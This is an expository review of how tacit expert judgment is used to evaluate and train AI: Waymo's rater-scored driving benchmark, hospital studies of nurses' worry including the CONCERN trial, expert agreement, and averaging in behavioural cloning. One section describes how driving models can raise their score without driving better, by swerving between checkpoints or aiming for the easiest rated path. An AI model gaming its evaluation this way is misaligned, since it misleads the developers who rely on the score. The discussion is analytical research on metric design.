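| 1.5 seconds late | 6.75 m | 12.75 m | 4 |
| Never | 9 m | 25 m | 4 |

A half-second difference does not lower the score, though it can matter a great deal to a driver. At the low end of the scale, braking late and not braking at all get the same score. The floor also removes any distinction raters made between a path worth 4 and one worth 0.

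A low score doesn't always mean bad driving. In one scene, raters had scored three paths, some that stayed in the lane and some that changed lanes. A model's plan ran between them at high speed and got a 4. That plan was probably bad, but the formula would also have given a 4 to a good plan that was far from all three paths.

### Does the score measure good driving?

Xu and colleagues first checked that RFS rises when a model is improved in ways that should help with rare events. Their basic model scored 7.14. Training on the new dataset raised this to 7.22, adding more cameras to 7.30, and sampling several answers to 7.39. The total gain of 0.25 equals one fewer minor fault in every four scenes. The order is reassuring, but it shows only that the score rises as engineers expected.

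RFS also differs from distance error, which Waymo's public ranking measures from the highest-rated path. Across 19 systems submitted to that ranking, the two measures were only weakly related. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares more recent test results, in which a system called FROST-Drive had a larger average distance error than one called DrivoR (3.57 metres against 2.96) but a higher RFS (7.86 against 7.78). This shows that the two scores measure different things, but not which one is better.

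The supplement to a later version of the Waymo paper, *WOD-E2E* (2026), reports a more useful check. The researchers made a simulated car follow the rated paths while other road users reacted to it, and recorded failures such as collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. The path ranked best by RFS was also the best on these measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for distance error. Choosing randomly among the three paths would match about 33% of the time.

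This is the closest thing to a test against outcomes, but it doesn't show what the raters add, because where they agree with the simulator, a developer could have used the simulator alone. The other 18% of cases could show what they add. Some may be rating mistakes, but in others the raters may have been right and the automatic checks wrong, such as when a car leaves the road to avoid a collision. Someone would have to show those scenes to other experienced drivers to find out.

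Xu and colleagues chose open-loop testing for new models on the Waymo dataset because simulating realistic camera images for every scene would have cost too much.

### Training on the raters' scores

A score that a program can calculate for any plan can also serve as a reward. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) used RFS this way to train a fairly small vision-language model, which takes in images and text. The model first learned to predict drivers' paths from 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare events. It then produced eight plans for each of fewer than 500 rated scenes, and training made the plans with an above-average RFS more likely. Its score on the hidden test set rose from 7.91 to 7.99, the best in Waymo's 2025 competition.

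That is a small gain, but it took very few human judgments. Xu and colleagues compare the system with AutoVLA, which used distance error as its reward and improved less. They conclude that training on the measure used in the test helps, though the two systems differed in other ways.

The training algorithm also affects what the model learns from the scores. Many developers, including Rowe and colleagues, use GRPO, which takes each plan's advantage (its score minus its group's average) and divides it by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose half the plans in one scene score 8.0 and half score 8.2, while in another scene half score 4 and half score 10. The better plans' advantages are 0.1 and 3 before the division, but +1 in both scenes after it. The model therefore learns as strongly from a difference the raters would hardly notice as from one they'd consider serious.

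In *NORD*, Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why GRPO does little for weaker driving models. On another driving benchmark with a rule-based score, their model improved by 0.7% with GRPO and by 11.7% with a version that leaves out the division. They then used that version with RFS on about 450 rated scenes. The model scored 7.709 on Waymo's test, with far less training data than Poutine.

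### How a model can exploit the score

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two ways for a model to raise its RFS without driving better:

- The formula checks only the positions at 3 and 5 seconds, so a plan can swerve in between as long as it is back in place when it counts.
- The formula takes the best match among three paths, so a model can learn to aim for whichever highly rated path is easiest to hit.

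The proposed training reward checks the position every second. It also replaces the best match with a weighted sum over all three paths, in which higher-rated paths get much larger weights. The weights depend only on the raters' scores, so the model can't change them by moving closer to one path.

This repair generally pushes the model towards one favourite path, although part of the reason for using raters was that several ways of driving can be acceptable. Suppose the ratings are 10, 8 and 4, the setting that controls the weights is 1, and the paths are far apart. A plan that exactly follows the path rated 10 gets about 8.8, while one that exactly follows the path rated 8 gets less than 1, instead of the 8 it would get under ordinary RFS. A lower setting would narrow the gap between the two plans' scores.

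Neither change would correct a bias that Waymo's labelers share, because they used the same rules to score the hidden test scenes and the validation scenes, which developers use for training.

### The best scores so far

The highest published score on the hidden test set is 8.135, from Seo and Joa's *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). They added a small controller to an existing driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. The controller sets how strongly the reasoning influences the path. Sun and colleagues reached 8.110 with a model that generates 64 paths, analyzes in detail the part of the camera image each would pass through, and selects the one with the highest predicted RFS. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal competition in 2026, but the rankings remain open.

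The gap of 0.025 between these two systems amounts to one minor fault in every 40 scenes. Xu and colleagues don't report inter-rater agreement or how many people scored each path, so it's hard to know whether the raters would notice a difference that small. They call the raters trained experts but don't describe their driving experience. A professional driver and someone who learned the scoring rules last month might give different scores, and we can't tell from the dataset whether they do.

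Rowe and colleagues found that the paths Waymo's recorded cars took scored 8.13 on the validation scenes. Their own model scored 8.12 on those scenes before it was trained on any ratings, and Seo and Joa's model scored 8.30 on a subset containing about three quarters of them. By this measure, models now match the recorded driving or do slightly better. They may be choosing better paths, but they may also have become better at producing paths close to a rated one, which wasn't a goal of the recorded driving.

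A closed-loop test would help separate these explanations, but existing tests don't. Seo and Joa's method passed 262 of 300 simulated scenes, compared with 252 for the unmodified model, but the controller in that test had trained on distance from recorded drives, not on raters' scores.

### Coaches who explain their scores

A learner can't tell from a score alone what to change. *Ego-Exo4D* (2023) is a large collection of videos of people doing skilled activities, including bike repair, dance and basketball, with spoken comments from experts in each activity. Two to five experts comment on each video, watching synchronized footage from the performer's head camera and the outside camera with the clearest view. They explain the performer's strengths and weaknesses and how these affect the result, and can draw on the picture. They also score the performer from 1 to 10.

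The researchers recorded speech because it was quick and kept the descriptions natural. The comments range from "Great footwork" to a remark that a dancer's hands should be a bit higher. That remark is tied to a particular moment in a video, so a program can measure where the hands were, whereas "a bit higher" would be nearly useless to a programmer in an interview. From enough such remarks, the program could estimate the height that dance teachers prefer, even if none of them could state it. This partly solves the problem that interviews are bad at eliciting quantities.

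The experts can only comment on what the cameras show. A bicycle mechanic can see that someone has picked the wrong tool, but not whether a bolt is tight enough, which the mechanic would normally check by hand. Adding a torque wrench reading to the recording would give the program that measurement, although the expert would still be judging by eye.

Developers have begun to train models to give this kind of feedback. *ExpertAF*, by Kumar Ashutosh and colleagues, uses the Ego-Exo4D commentary to train a model that takes video of someone playing basketball or football and produces advice on what to improve. Such models are hard to grade fairly, because a model that writes "great footwork" under every dance video will often match an expert's words without using anything in the video. The experts' 1-to-10 scores are a clearer target, and because several experts comment on each video, researchers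 can check whether a model agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with one another. Such agreement still wouldn't show that the advice works. To test that, learners would have to practise with advice from the model or from a coach, without knowing which, and other coaches would have to judge who improved more.

### Rating a drive and taking the wheel

Rating avoids several of the problems with takeovers. Someone who rates a path has clearly looked at it, so there is no silence to interpret. She doesn't have to steer, so awkward controls can't spoil her answer. She also has time to go back through the recording, so in the ten-step truck example she could find the real mistake at step 6.

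Waymo's software lets raters move through the full 20 seconds of a recording and check each path against what the other road users went on to do. This helps them spot a collision, but it can make them unfair to a driver who had to decide without knowing what would happen next.

Suppose a car in the next lane drifts slightly on 100 occasions and cuts in on 20 of them, and nothing in the sensor data distinguishes those 20. A truck that always keeps its speed commits 20 safety faults, loses 2 points for each, and averages 9.6 out of 10. If the truck always eases off instead, it brakes needlessly 80 times, loses 1 point each time, and averages 9.2. A policy trained on these scores would learn to keep its speed. Easing off would score higher only if the chance of a cut-in were above one in three. If raters took off another 2 points for a slow reaction to each cut-in, both trucks would average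 9.2.

Few truck drivers would accept a one-in-three chance of a dangerous cut-in to avoid a little braking, because they are in the truck. A rater loses nothing if the path ends in a crash. Raters may well forgive light braking that turned out to be unnecessary, but the published rules don't tell them to. The choice of scenes probably offsets some of this bias, because Waymo selected moments when something unusual happened. A model trained on these scenes will get more examples of cut-ins per drifting car than it would from an ordinary road.

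Having no stake in the outcome also has advantages, because a rater at a desk has less reason than a driver to be nervous. But a rater can't feel the truck. She has to work out from a line on a screen whether the braking would throw a passenger forward or make the load shift. Raters are therefore likely to miss much of the discomfort that leads some car owners to take over.

Researchers could measure the effect of hindsight quite cheaply by stopping each recording at the critical moment, asking for scores, then playing the rest and asking again. If they used recordings of real takeovers and included the drivers involved among the scorers, they could also see how often drivers still think, after watching the whole event, that they were right to take the wheel.

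## Hospital studies of nurses' worry as a signal

A ward nurse who worries about a patient usually finds out within a day or two whether she was right, and the hospital's records show what happened. This is why researchers have best tested tacit judgment against real outcomes in hospitals. They have measured nurses' worry by asking them about it directly and by inferring it from how they keep their charts.

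### Asking nurses for a number

Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign*, had nurses at the Mayo Clinic score every patient from 0 to 4 on a scale called the Worry Factor, at the start of each shift and whenever their view changed. About 150 staff helped design the scale. A score of 0 or 1 means the nurse doesn't think the patient is actively getting worse. A score of 2 or more means the nurse thinks the patient is actively getting worse, with higher scores for greater worry or certainty. Nurses don't have to give a reason, so the scale can record judgments they couldn't explain.

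The records cover 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift) in two medical and two surgical units. The researchers examined 492 events in which a nurse had given a 3 or 4, or had given a 2 and asked for someone to come to the bedside. Three reviewers, including a doctor and an experienced nurse, assessed each event without knowing the score. They confirmed 380 events (77%), meaning that at least two reviewers thought the patient was getting significantly worse and would have benefited from a doctor's visit.

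Nurses with less than a year of experience were right 68% of the time, compared with 79% for the rest. This fits Militello's suggestion that nurses learn the main strategies within about two years.

The scores also predicted transfers to intensive care within the next 24 hours, with an area under the curve of 0.964. This measure is roughly the chance that a patient who was about to be transferred had a higher score than one who wasn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because transfers are rare, most alarms can be false even when the area under the curve is high. On an average day, 0.15% of patients went to intensive care, compared with 5.8% of those with a score of 4.

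Charge nurses, who oversee a unit, independently scored some of the same patients. The two nurses gave the same score 70% of the time and agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating at all. Chance could explain much of the second figure. At the start of a shift, nurses gave 98% of patients a 0 or 1, and two nurses scoring at random in those proportions would agree on whether a patient was deteriorating about 96% of the time. The patients with two scores were probably more worrying than average, which would lower the chance agreement, but it's hard to say how much of the agreement reflects shared judgment without knowing how those patients were chosen.

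The 77% figure is also incomplete because it covers only patients whom nurses flagged. The study could not detect cases in which a patient got worse unnoticed and recovered without an emergency.

It is also unclear how much of the worry was tacit. The nurses could see the patients' vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and may have reasoned from them. Romero-Brufau and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the Worry Factor did better than most published warning scores based on vital signs, which suggests that nurses were using something more. The evidence would be stronger if they had run a vital-sign score on the same patients, since the published scores came from other studies. The Mayo nurses were also carefully selected and highly trained.

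### Worry that causes its own confirmation

When nurses in the Mayo study raised a worry score to 2 during a shift, they called a doctor or other prescriber in 93% of cases, and for a 4 they called in 98%. The call may lead to the transfer that is then taken as evidence that the nurse was right.

Suppose 1,000 patients are equally ill, and a nurse chooses 100 of them at random and says she is worried about them. Doctors examine those 100 and move ten to intensive care to be safe. They move nine of the other 900. The patients sheworried about were ten times as likely to be transferred, even though she chose them at random.

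This affects some outcomes more than others. A rapid response team is a group of specialists who come to the bedside of a patient who is getting worse, and the most common reason for calling one is that a nurse is worried. The fact that 63% of scores of 4 led to such a call within 24 hours is therefore weak evidence that the scores were accurate. A transfer is somewhat better evidence because someone else usually has to agree to it. Even after a score of 4, prescribers came to the bedside in only 43% of cases, so they weren't simply doing what worried nurses wanted. The three reviewers provide the best check because they judged the patient's condition rather than the staff's response. But they worked from the medical record after the event, so knowing how the case turned out may have influenced them.

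Researchers could avoid the problem by counting only deaths or cardiac arrests, which nobody orders, but they would then make the opposite error. Suppose 100 patients will have a cardiac arrest unless someone steps in. The nurse worries about 80 of them, and treatment saves 60 of those. Of the 40 patients who still have an arrest, she had worried about 20. She spotted 80% of the patients in danger, but she would appear to have spotted only half, and the 60 she helped to save would look like false alarms.

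The same problem arises when drivers take over in time to prevent a crash. A randomised trial can show which error is larger, unlike more records of this sort, because it compares what happens to patients when staff do and don't get the signal.

### The Dutch checklist

Douw and colleagues' review of what makes nurses worry led to a checklist, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score, with nine indicators such as changes in breathing. In a prospective study, nurses on three surgical wards filled it in once a shift and whenever they felt worried, so their worry was recorded before anyone knew the outcome. The researchers then looked at unexpected deaths and unplanned moves to intensive or high-dependency care.

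Every indicator was associated with these outcomes, and adding the checklist to a score based on vital signs improved the predictions. So nurses on the surgical wards noticed something useful that the vital signs didn't show, but the test included no medical wards. The outcomes also included unplanned moves, and nurses' worry may again have led to some of them.

A checklist gives doctors something specific to look at and gives developers separate inputs for a program. The Worry Factor is more useful when a nurse knows something is wrong but can't say what. Either could cause extra work. *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* raises the possibility that relying on worry leads to unnecessary calls and overuse of emergency teams. Nurses also have to fill in another form.

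### Reading worry from the chart

A team led by Sarah Rossetti at Columbia University and Kenrick Cato, now at the University of Pennsylvania, built a system called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) that looks for signs of worry in records nurses already keep. Nurses chart more when a patient worries them. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* page summarises an early study of about 15,000 patients, in which those who died had 6 to 10 more vital signs recorded within 48 hours than survivors, and about one more optional comment.

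Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, list what a version of the program used:

- how often nurses recorded each vital sign, and whether they recorded all five together or only one;
- how often they added a comment to a reading;
- whether they gave an as-needed drug or held back a scheduled one;
- whether they wrote a note, and whether it mentioned things like chest pain or an abnormal mental state;
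- whether they did these things at a common or an uncommon time.

The program mostly ignores the readings themselves. A heart rate of 60 and one of 140 both count as one check.

Rossetti (2025) gives two examples in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*. A nurse might check a patient's vital signs every two hours when the unit requires it every six. Or she might hold back a dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is about 60 and is usually about 90. A rate of 60 is normal for most people, so a program that checks only the number might not flag it, but the withheld dose shows that someone who knew the patient thought something was wrong.

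Comments on oxygen readings are another useful trace. Nurses told the researchers that they often write one when they have to keep turning up a patient's oxygen to hold the reading at a normal level. The comment is then a sign that the patient is getting worse, even though the reading looks fine. An engineer would probably not have guessed this from the data, so the interviews helped the developers interpret the trace.

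Developers trained the trial version of the program on 217,166 hospital stays to predict whether a patient would deteriorate in the next 24 hours. The training data had no labels showing when a nurse was worried. The program learned which charting patterns tend to come before bad outcomes, and the researchers' explanation is that these patterns reflect nurses' worry. As with any behavioural trace, there may be other explanations, such as a doctor's order for frequent checks. The training outcomes also included unplanned transfers to intensive care, which worried nurses can help bring about, so the program may have learned partly to predict the effects of nurses' worry.

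An event 48 hours after a high CONCERN score was about as likely as one 6 hours after a high score based on vital signs. The developers often describe this as 42 hours more warning, but it doesn't mean that the typical patient's CONCERN score rose 42 hours sooner.

### A trial with 74 hospital units

The team then tested CONCERN in four hospitals in the northeastern United States between October 2020 and October 2022, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. It was a cluster-randomised trial, in which a computer randomly assigned whole units to one group or the other. In 37 units, staff saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name, updated every hour, and could click on it to see the reasons for the colour. The other 37 units provided their usual care.

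The analysis covered about 60,000 admissions. These are the main results from Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, an earlier version of the paper:

| Outcome | With the icon (33,024 stays) | Without it (27,869 stays) | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower risk |
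| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher risk |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 11.2% shorter |

There was no clear difference in cardiac arrests or in readmissions within 30 days. The paper's figure of 11.2% is probably too high, because the two averages differ by 8.6%, and the adjusted ratio reported with it, 0.914, also corresponds to a difference of 8.6%.

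NEJM Journal Watch puts the death rates at 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. This somewhat overstates the benefit because, by chance, the group without the icon had 12 intensive care units and the other had 9, and intensive care patients are more likely to die. The 35.6% reduction accounts for this difference, so it's the better figure. Even at the low end of its margin of error, the reduction was 22%, which is very large for a coloured icon.

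The researchers followed each patient only until the first bad event, so someone who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer and not as a death. More transfers could therefore make deaths appear to fall. This seems unlikely to explain the whole result. After adjusting for group size, the units with the icon had about 58 more transfers and about 133 fewer deaths. Even if all 58 patients had died, more than half of the reduction would remain.

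Columbia University also describes a follow-up of 1,013 hospital stays with an unplanned transfer, in which patients from units with the icon were less likely to die than those from other units. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than the trial, because the icon may have led staff to transfer patients who were less ill. That would lower the death rate among transferred patients even if the icon saved no one.

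### What the icon changed

The rise in transfers to intensive care is the hardest result to interpret. *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*, published by one researcher's university, CU Anschutz, says it reflects timely care. Yet *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a review of a common score based on vital signs, treats fewer admissions to intensive care as the favourable result. A transfer may save a patient or use a bed unnecessarily, and the number of transfers doesn't show which. The fall in deaths makes it more plausible that these transfers helped patients. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for the medical site JournalFeed, was enthusiastic but thought hospitals should expand their intensive care before adopting such a system.

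An accurate warning doesn't always help. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized (2013)*, 10.4% of patients who triggered an alert died, compared with 1.2% of the others. But telling a nurse about the alert made no difference to deaths or transfers, possibly because the nurses already knew those patients were in danger. CONCERN showed its icon to doctors as well, and Rossetti and colleagues assume that the nurse is usually aware of the danger and the rest of the team isn't. On this view, CONCERN mainly passes the nurse's judgment on to the rest of the team.

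The trial can't confirm that explanation. Staff in the units with the icon also received training, posters and pocket cards, which may have made them more alert. No units received an equally prominent icon based on vital signs, so the trial shows that CONCERN helped, but not that using nurses' charting made it better than an ordinary warning.

Doctors and nurses in the trial still decided whether to examine a patient, change a drug or do nothing, under the same hospital rules as before. They could ignore a red icon if the patient looked well. The trial did not test a machine that acts by itself. A machine that ordered transfers would lack this safeguard, and the trial did not measure how many of its orders would be mistakes. Extra checks also show that a patient needs attention but not what to do, so they would be a poor basis for a policy that chooses treatments.

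CONCERN needs nurses to keep looking at patients because their behaviour is its input, whereas a robot or car trained by behavioural cloning is meant to work without the expert. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says the system wouldn't work without nurses' decisions and opinions. A hospital that used CONCERN to justify having fewer nurses would be removing the people whose behaviour its warnings depend on.

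### Combining traces with vital signs

If nurses' behaviour and patients' vital signs contain different information, a program that uses both should do better than one that uses either alone. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, tested this by predicting death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead, using 63,285 intensive care stays from a database covering 208 American hospitals.

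They measured success with the F-measure, which combines the share of alarms that are right (P) with the share of endangered patients who get an alarm (R):

F = 2PR / (P + R)

It is high only if both shares are high. The last column of the table gives the number of alarms for 1,000 patients, about 27 of whom would die or have a cardiac arrest at the rate in the study's test data.

| Information used | F-measure | Endangered patients flagged | Alarms that were right | Alarms per 1,000 patients |
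|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 0.16 | 24% | 12% | 54 |
| How often nurses recorded observations | 0.19 | 23% | 19% | 33 |
| Both | 0.25 | 28% | 26% | 29 |

With both kinds of information, the program raised about half as many alarms as the vital-sign score and found slightly more of the patients in danger, but it still missed almost three quarters of those patients.

The comparison puts vital signs at a slight disadvantage because the researchers used a standard score with a fixed cut-off for vital signs, but fitted the other two models to the data. Some of the combined model's advantage may come from weighting each vital sign better rather than from including the nurses' worry. The researchers could have measured how much by also fitting a model to the vital signs alone.

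The traces were also cruder than CONCERN's. The database had no clock times, so the program couldn't detect when nurses checked patients at unusual hours. Wan and colleagues tried sorting patients by how their readings and checks rose and fell over the day, but this did barely better than chance. A simple count of checks may be a weaker sign of worry in intensive care, where frequent checks are routine, than on an ordinary ward.

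### When charting changes

CONCERN's measure of worry depends entirely on when nurses choose to write something down. Rossetti and colleagues expect nurses to make fewer manual entries as new monitors send readings straight to the record. They think nurses will add more comments instead, and they plan to adapt the program.

Equipment can also increase how often nurses record vital signs. *The Effect of Continuous Versus Periodic Vital Sign Monitoring on Disease Severity* reports that nurses filed more extra sets of vital signs after their wards introduced continuous monitoring, but that patients who later went to intensive care were no more or less ill than before. A program trained on the old records might have treated the extra sets as a sign that the nurses had become more worried about everyone. Software that drafts nursing notes could cause a similar problem, because an automatic note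 doesn't show that the nurse thought one was needed.

Even without new equipment, the timing isn't always reliable, because nurses on a busy shift sometimes enter several hours of readings in one go. A program can detect this, but by then the warning may be too late.

Nurses may also change their charting because they know a program is scoring it. A nurse who can't get a doctor to come might record a few extra readings to turn the icon yellow. If she is right about the patient, this could be a good use of the system, but her charting then becomes a deliberate message, which she could exaggerate. Another nurse might leave out a comment to avoid a fuss. The icon can also reinforce its own signal, because when a doctor sees yellow and asks for checks every two hours, the program counts those checks as further signs of worry.

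*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan to update the program during the trial as charting habits changed. According to Rossetti, the developers instead checked its performance at the first site before starting at the second, found that it needed no changes, and used one version throughout. So the signal seems to have remained reliable for about a year while nurses knew about it. It might be less reliable if managers began using the scores to judge nurses or decide staffing.

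A trace also reflects which patients get attention. If nurses check some groups less often, perhaps because of a language barrier, the program may wrongly infer that they are less worried about those patients. The developers adjusted the colours to reduce demographic disparities. In a later analysis described by Columbia University, the risk of death fell more for patients whose first language wasn't English.

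A hospital whose charting has changed could retrain the program on newer records, but those records would include the effects of the program itself. Patients whom a red icon helped to save would appear as heavily charted patients who came to no harm, so the retrained program might no longer treat heavy charting as a warning sign. The original plan included a final phase in which the program would run without showing staff the icon. Records from that phase would avoid this problem, but switching the icon off would be hard to justify after a trial that found a third fewer deaths with it.

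## How far experts agree and what to do when they do not

CONCERN pools the habits of thousands of nurses, and driving models pool the takeovers of many drivers. Pooling is easiest to justify when the experts would mostly judge the same case the same way. If they wouldn't, developers have to decide whose judgment the machine should learn.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two people agree, but two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two triage nurses, who decide how soon emergency patients need a doctor, sort the same 100 patients:

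| | Nurse B: urgent | Nurse B: can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse A: urgent | 20 | 10 |
| Nurse A: can wait | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 patients, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.80. Each nurse calls 30% of the patients urgent. If they did so at random, they would agree 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time, so the chance agreement p_e is 0.58. Kappa is then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

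A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. When urgent cases are rare, kappa can be low even though two nurses nearly always agree. If they both call 2 of 100 patients urgent, disagree on 6 and agree that the other 92 can wait, they agree 94% of the time but kappa is only 0.37. The 93% agreement between nurses using the Worry Factor was hard to interpret for the same reason.

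### Pilots, surgeons, triage nurses and drivers

Agreement varies a lot between trades, and also between studies of the same trade.

In a European project that Paul O'Connor and colleagues described in 2002, 105 flight instructors from 14 airlines watched eight videos of crews in a simulator and rated the pilots' teamwork and decisions. About 80% rated consistently. On average, the instructors were within one point of a reference score on a five-point scale. A panel of experienced instructors had set the reference score, so the study compares instructors with other instructors.

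Melina Vassiliou and colleagues (2005) asked trained observers to score 21 people, from junior trainees to senior surgeons, on separating a gallbladder from the liver. The observers' scores had a high intraclass correlation of 0.89, which means that roughly 89% of the variation in scores came from real differences between performances. But it's easier for observers to agree when skill levels differ this much.

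In a 1998 study by Richard Wuerz and colleagues, 87 emergency staff triaged five written cases, with a kappa of only 0.35. A year later, Robert Beveridge and colleagues had ten doctors and ten nurses sort 50 written cases using a Canadian scale with five levels of urgency, and reported a kappa of 0.80. Yet two randomly chosen raters picked the same level only 54% of the time. Kappa can be this much higher because the version they used gives partial credit for near misses. The 54% is more relevant to a developer who trains on the exact levels.

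Moosavi, Omidvar-Tehrani and colleagues (2017), in *Annotation of Car Trajectories based on Driving Patterns*, asked seven people to mark where each manoeuvre ended in recordings of 50 car trips. Two people marked each trip, using a map and graphs of speed and direction. They disagreed widely, even when marks up to 200 metres apart counted as a match. Four of the seven were students, two were researchers and one was a car insurance expert, so the study is weak evidence about professional drivers. It does show how hard it is to agree on when something began or ended, which matters for any method that has to find the moment of a mistake.

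### Why agreement is not accuracy

If every triage nurse in a hospital has learned that heart attacks start with chest pain, they may all wrongly agree that a woman with nausea and an aching jaw can wait.

Disagreement between experts reveals more about their accuracy than agreement does, at least when a case has one right answer. If two nurses disagree about 20 of 100 patients, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. If they agree about every patient, their error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

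The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when to trust an expert's intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman was known for studying the failures of intuition and Klein for studying its successes, but they agreed on two conditions:

- The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert can notice really do predict what happens.
- The expert must have had long practice with good feedback, so that she could learn those regularities.

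They add that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right, and that people can be skilled at one part of their job and not at another.

The truck driver probably meets both conditions when she judges whether a drifting car will cut in, because she usually finds out within seconds. A triage nurse may never learn what happened to a patient she sent to the waiting room, so several triage nurses can make the same mistake for years without finding out.

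John Birkmeyer and colleagues tested surgeons' judgments against outcomes in a 2013 study in Michigan. Twenty surgeons each submitted a video of a stomach bypass operation, and at least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing whose it was. The researchers then compared the ratings with the surgeons' results in more than 10,000 patients. Patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons had complications 14.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. Surgeons can therefore see differences in a colleague's technique that are linked to patients' complications. The study can't show that better technique caused all of the difference, because skilled surgeons may also choose patients better or work with better teams.

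### Three reasons experts disagree

Experts sometimes disagree because one of them has made an error, such as misreading a case or losing concentration. In the study by Wuerz and colleagues, only 24% of the participants repeated their ratings on all five cases when they saw them again, so some of the disagreement between participants came from individuals rating inconsistently.

Experts may disagree because one is more skilled and notices a cue that another misses. Showing them the same case again won't reveal this, because the weaker expert may make the same mistake every time. Researchers need to know the outcomes or compare the two experts on many other cases.

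Experts sometimes disagree because there are several good ways to do a task. Pilots can hold altitude with different controls, and the people supervising simulated robot arms often preferred a different grasp from the robots'. In such cases both experts can be right, and the passage of time won't change that.

Discussion can help separate slips from real differences in judgment, although the best figures come from work on text rather than physical tasks. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites a project in which researchers compared pairs of summaries. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, compared with 50% by chance. After they talked the pairs over, they agreed about 95% of the time. This may mean that most of the disagreement came from slips, but people may also give way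 in discussion, as a junior nurse might to a senior one when they discuss a patient. It would help to record everyone's answers before and after the discussion and check both sets against what happened to the patient.

### What averaging does to two good answers

Suppose half of a company's drivers pass an obstacle 1 metre to the left and half pass it 1 metre to the right. Many policies learn by making the squared distance from the recorded actions as small as possible. If a is the policy's sideways position, with left as −1 and right as 1, the average squared error is

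½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

The error is smallest at a = 0, where the obstacle is. Passing on the right, as half of the drivers did, gives an error of 2, compared with 1 for driving into the obstacle, so the training process scores the crash as the better choice.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, recorded demonstrations of two valid ways to grasp a piece of tissue with a real surgical robot. A policy that averaged the two grasps never succeeded. Another policy, which had settled on one of them during training, succeeded 85% of the time.

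Preference labels can hide the same problem. Suppose 60 of 100 drivers firmly prefer passing on the left and 40 firmly prefer the right. The Bradley-Terry model fits their answers with a reward gap of

r_left − r_right = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

The gap would be the same if all 100 drivers hardly cared which side they passed on and each chose left 60% of the time. It therefore looks like a mild preference for the left, which none of these drivers has. A policy that maximises the reward will also pass on the left every time, so the 40 drivers' labels have no effect on which side it chooses.

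Some methods for dealing with mistaken labels go further. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, propose a training score called Soft-TAC. With Δ as the reward gap and α as a setting for sensitivity, a label that agrees with the gap adds tanh(αΔ) to the score, and one that disagrees subtracts it. For the 100 drivers, the average is

0.6·tanh(αΔ) − 0.4·tanh(αΔ) = 0.2·tanh(αΔ)

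This keeps rising as the gap grows, so training pushes the gap far beyond 0.41, just as it would if everyone preferred the left. That's the right result if the 40 labels are mistakes. In a racing game where the labels came from lap times, Soft-TAC produced an average best lap of 270.7 seconds, compared with 277.7 for the usual method. But if the 40 labels reflect what those drivers actually prefer, Soft-TAC treats their view as noise.

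### Policies that keep several ways of acting

Developers can instead train a policy to produce a range of actions. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a movement, so different starting numbers could lead to a pass on the left or on the right.

In practice, this often fails. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ten policies for a robot to turn a T-shaped block by 180 degrees, which it could do by pushing the block either way round. The training data included a mirror image of every demonstration, so the two directions were exactly balanced. All ten policies still favoured one direction, on average in 97.6% of attempts, and eight never used the other. The favoured direction varied between training runs, so neither was simply easier.

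Zhang and colleagues blame the way training randomly matches movements with random numbers, which means very similar inputs can lead to opposite movements. The policy learns something in between, and small chance differences during training then push it toward one movement. The researchers instead match each movement with the most similar random numbers available. On three tasks with two solutions, policies trained this way used the rarer solution 6 to 14.6 times as often as before. On two tasks with a real humanoid robot, the policies used both solutions equally.

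Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared policies on 28 common tests and found that those predicting a single action did about as well as those producing a range of actions, except on a few tasks that needed high precision. On the block-turning task, averaging 64 of a policy's possible actions at each decision lowered success only from 97% to 95%.

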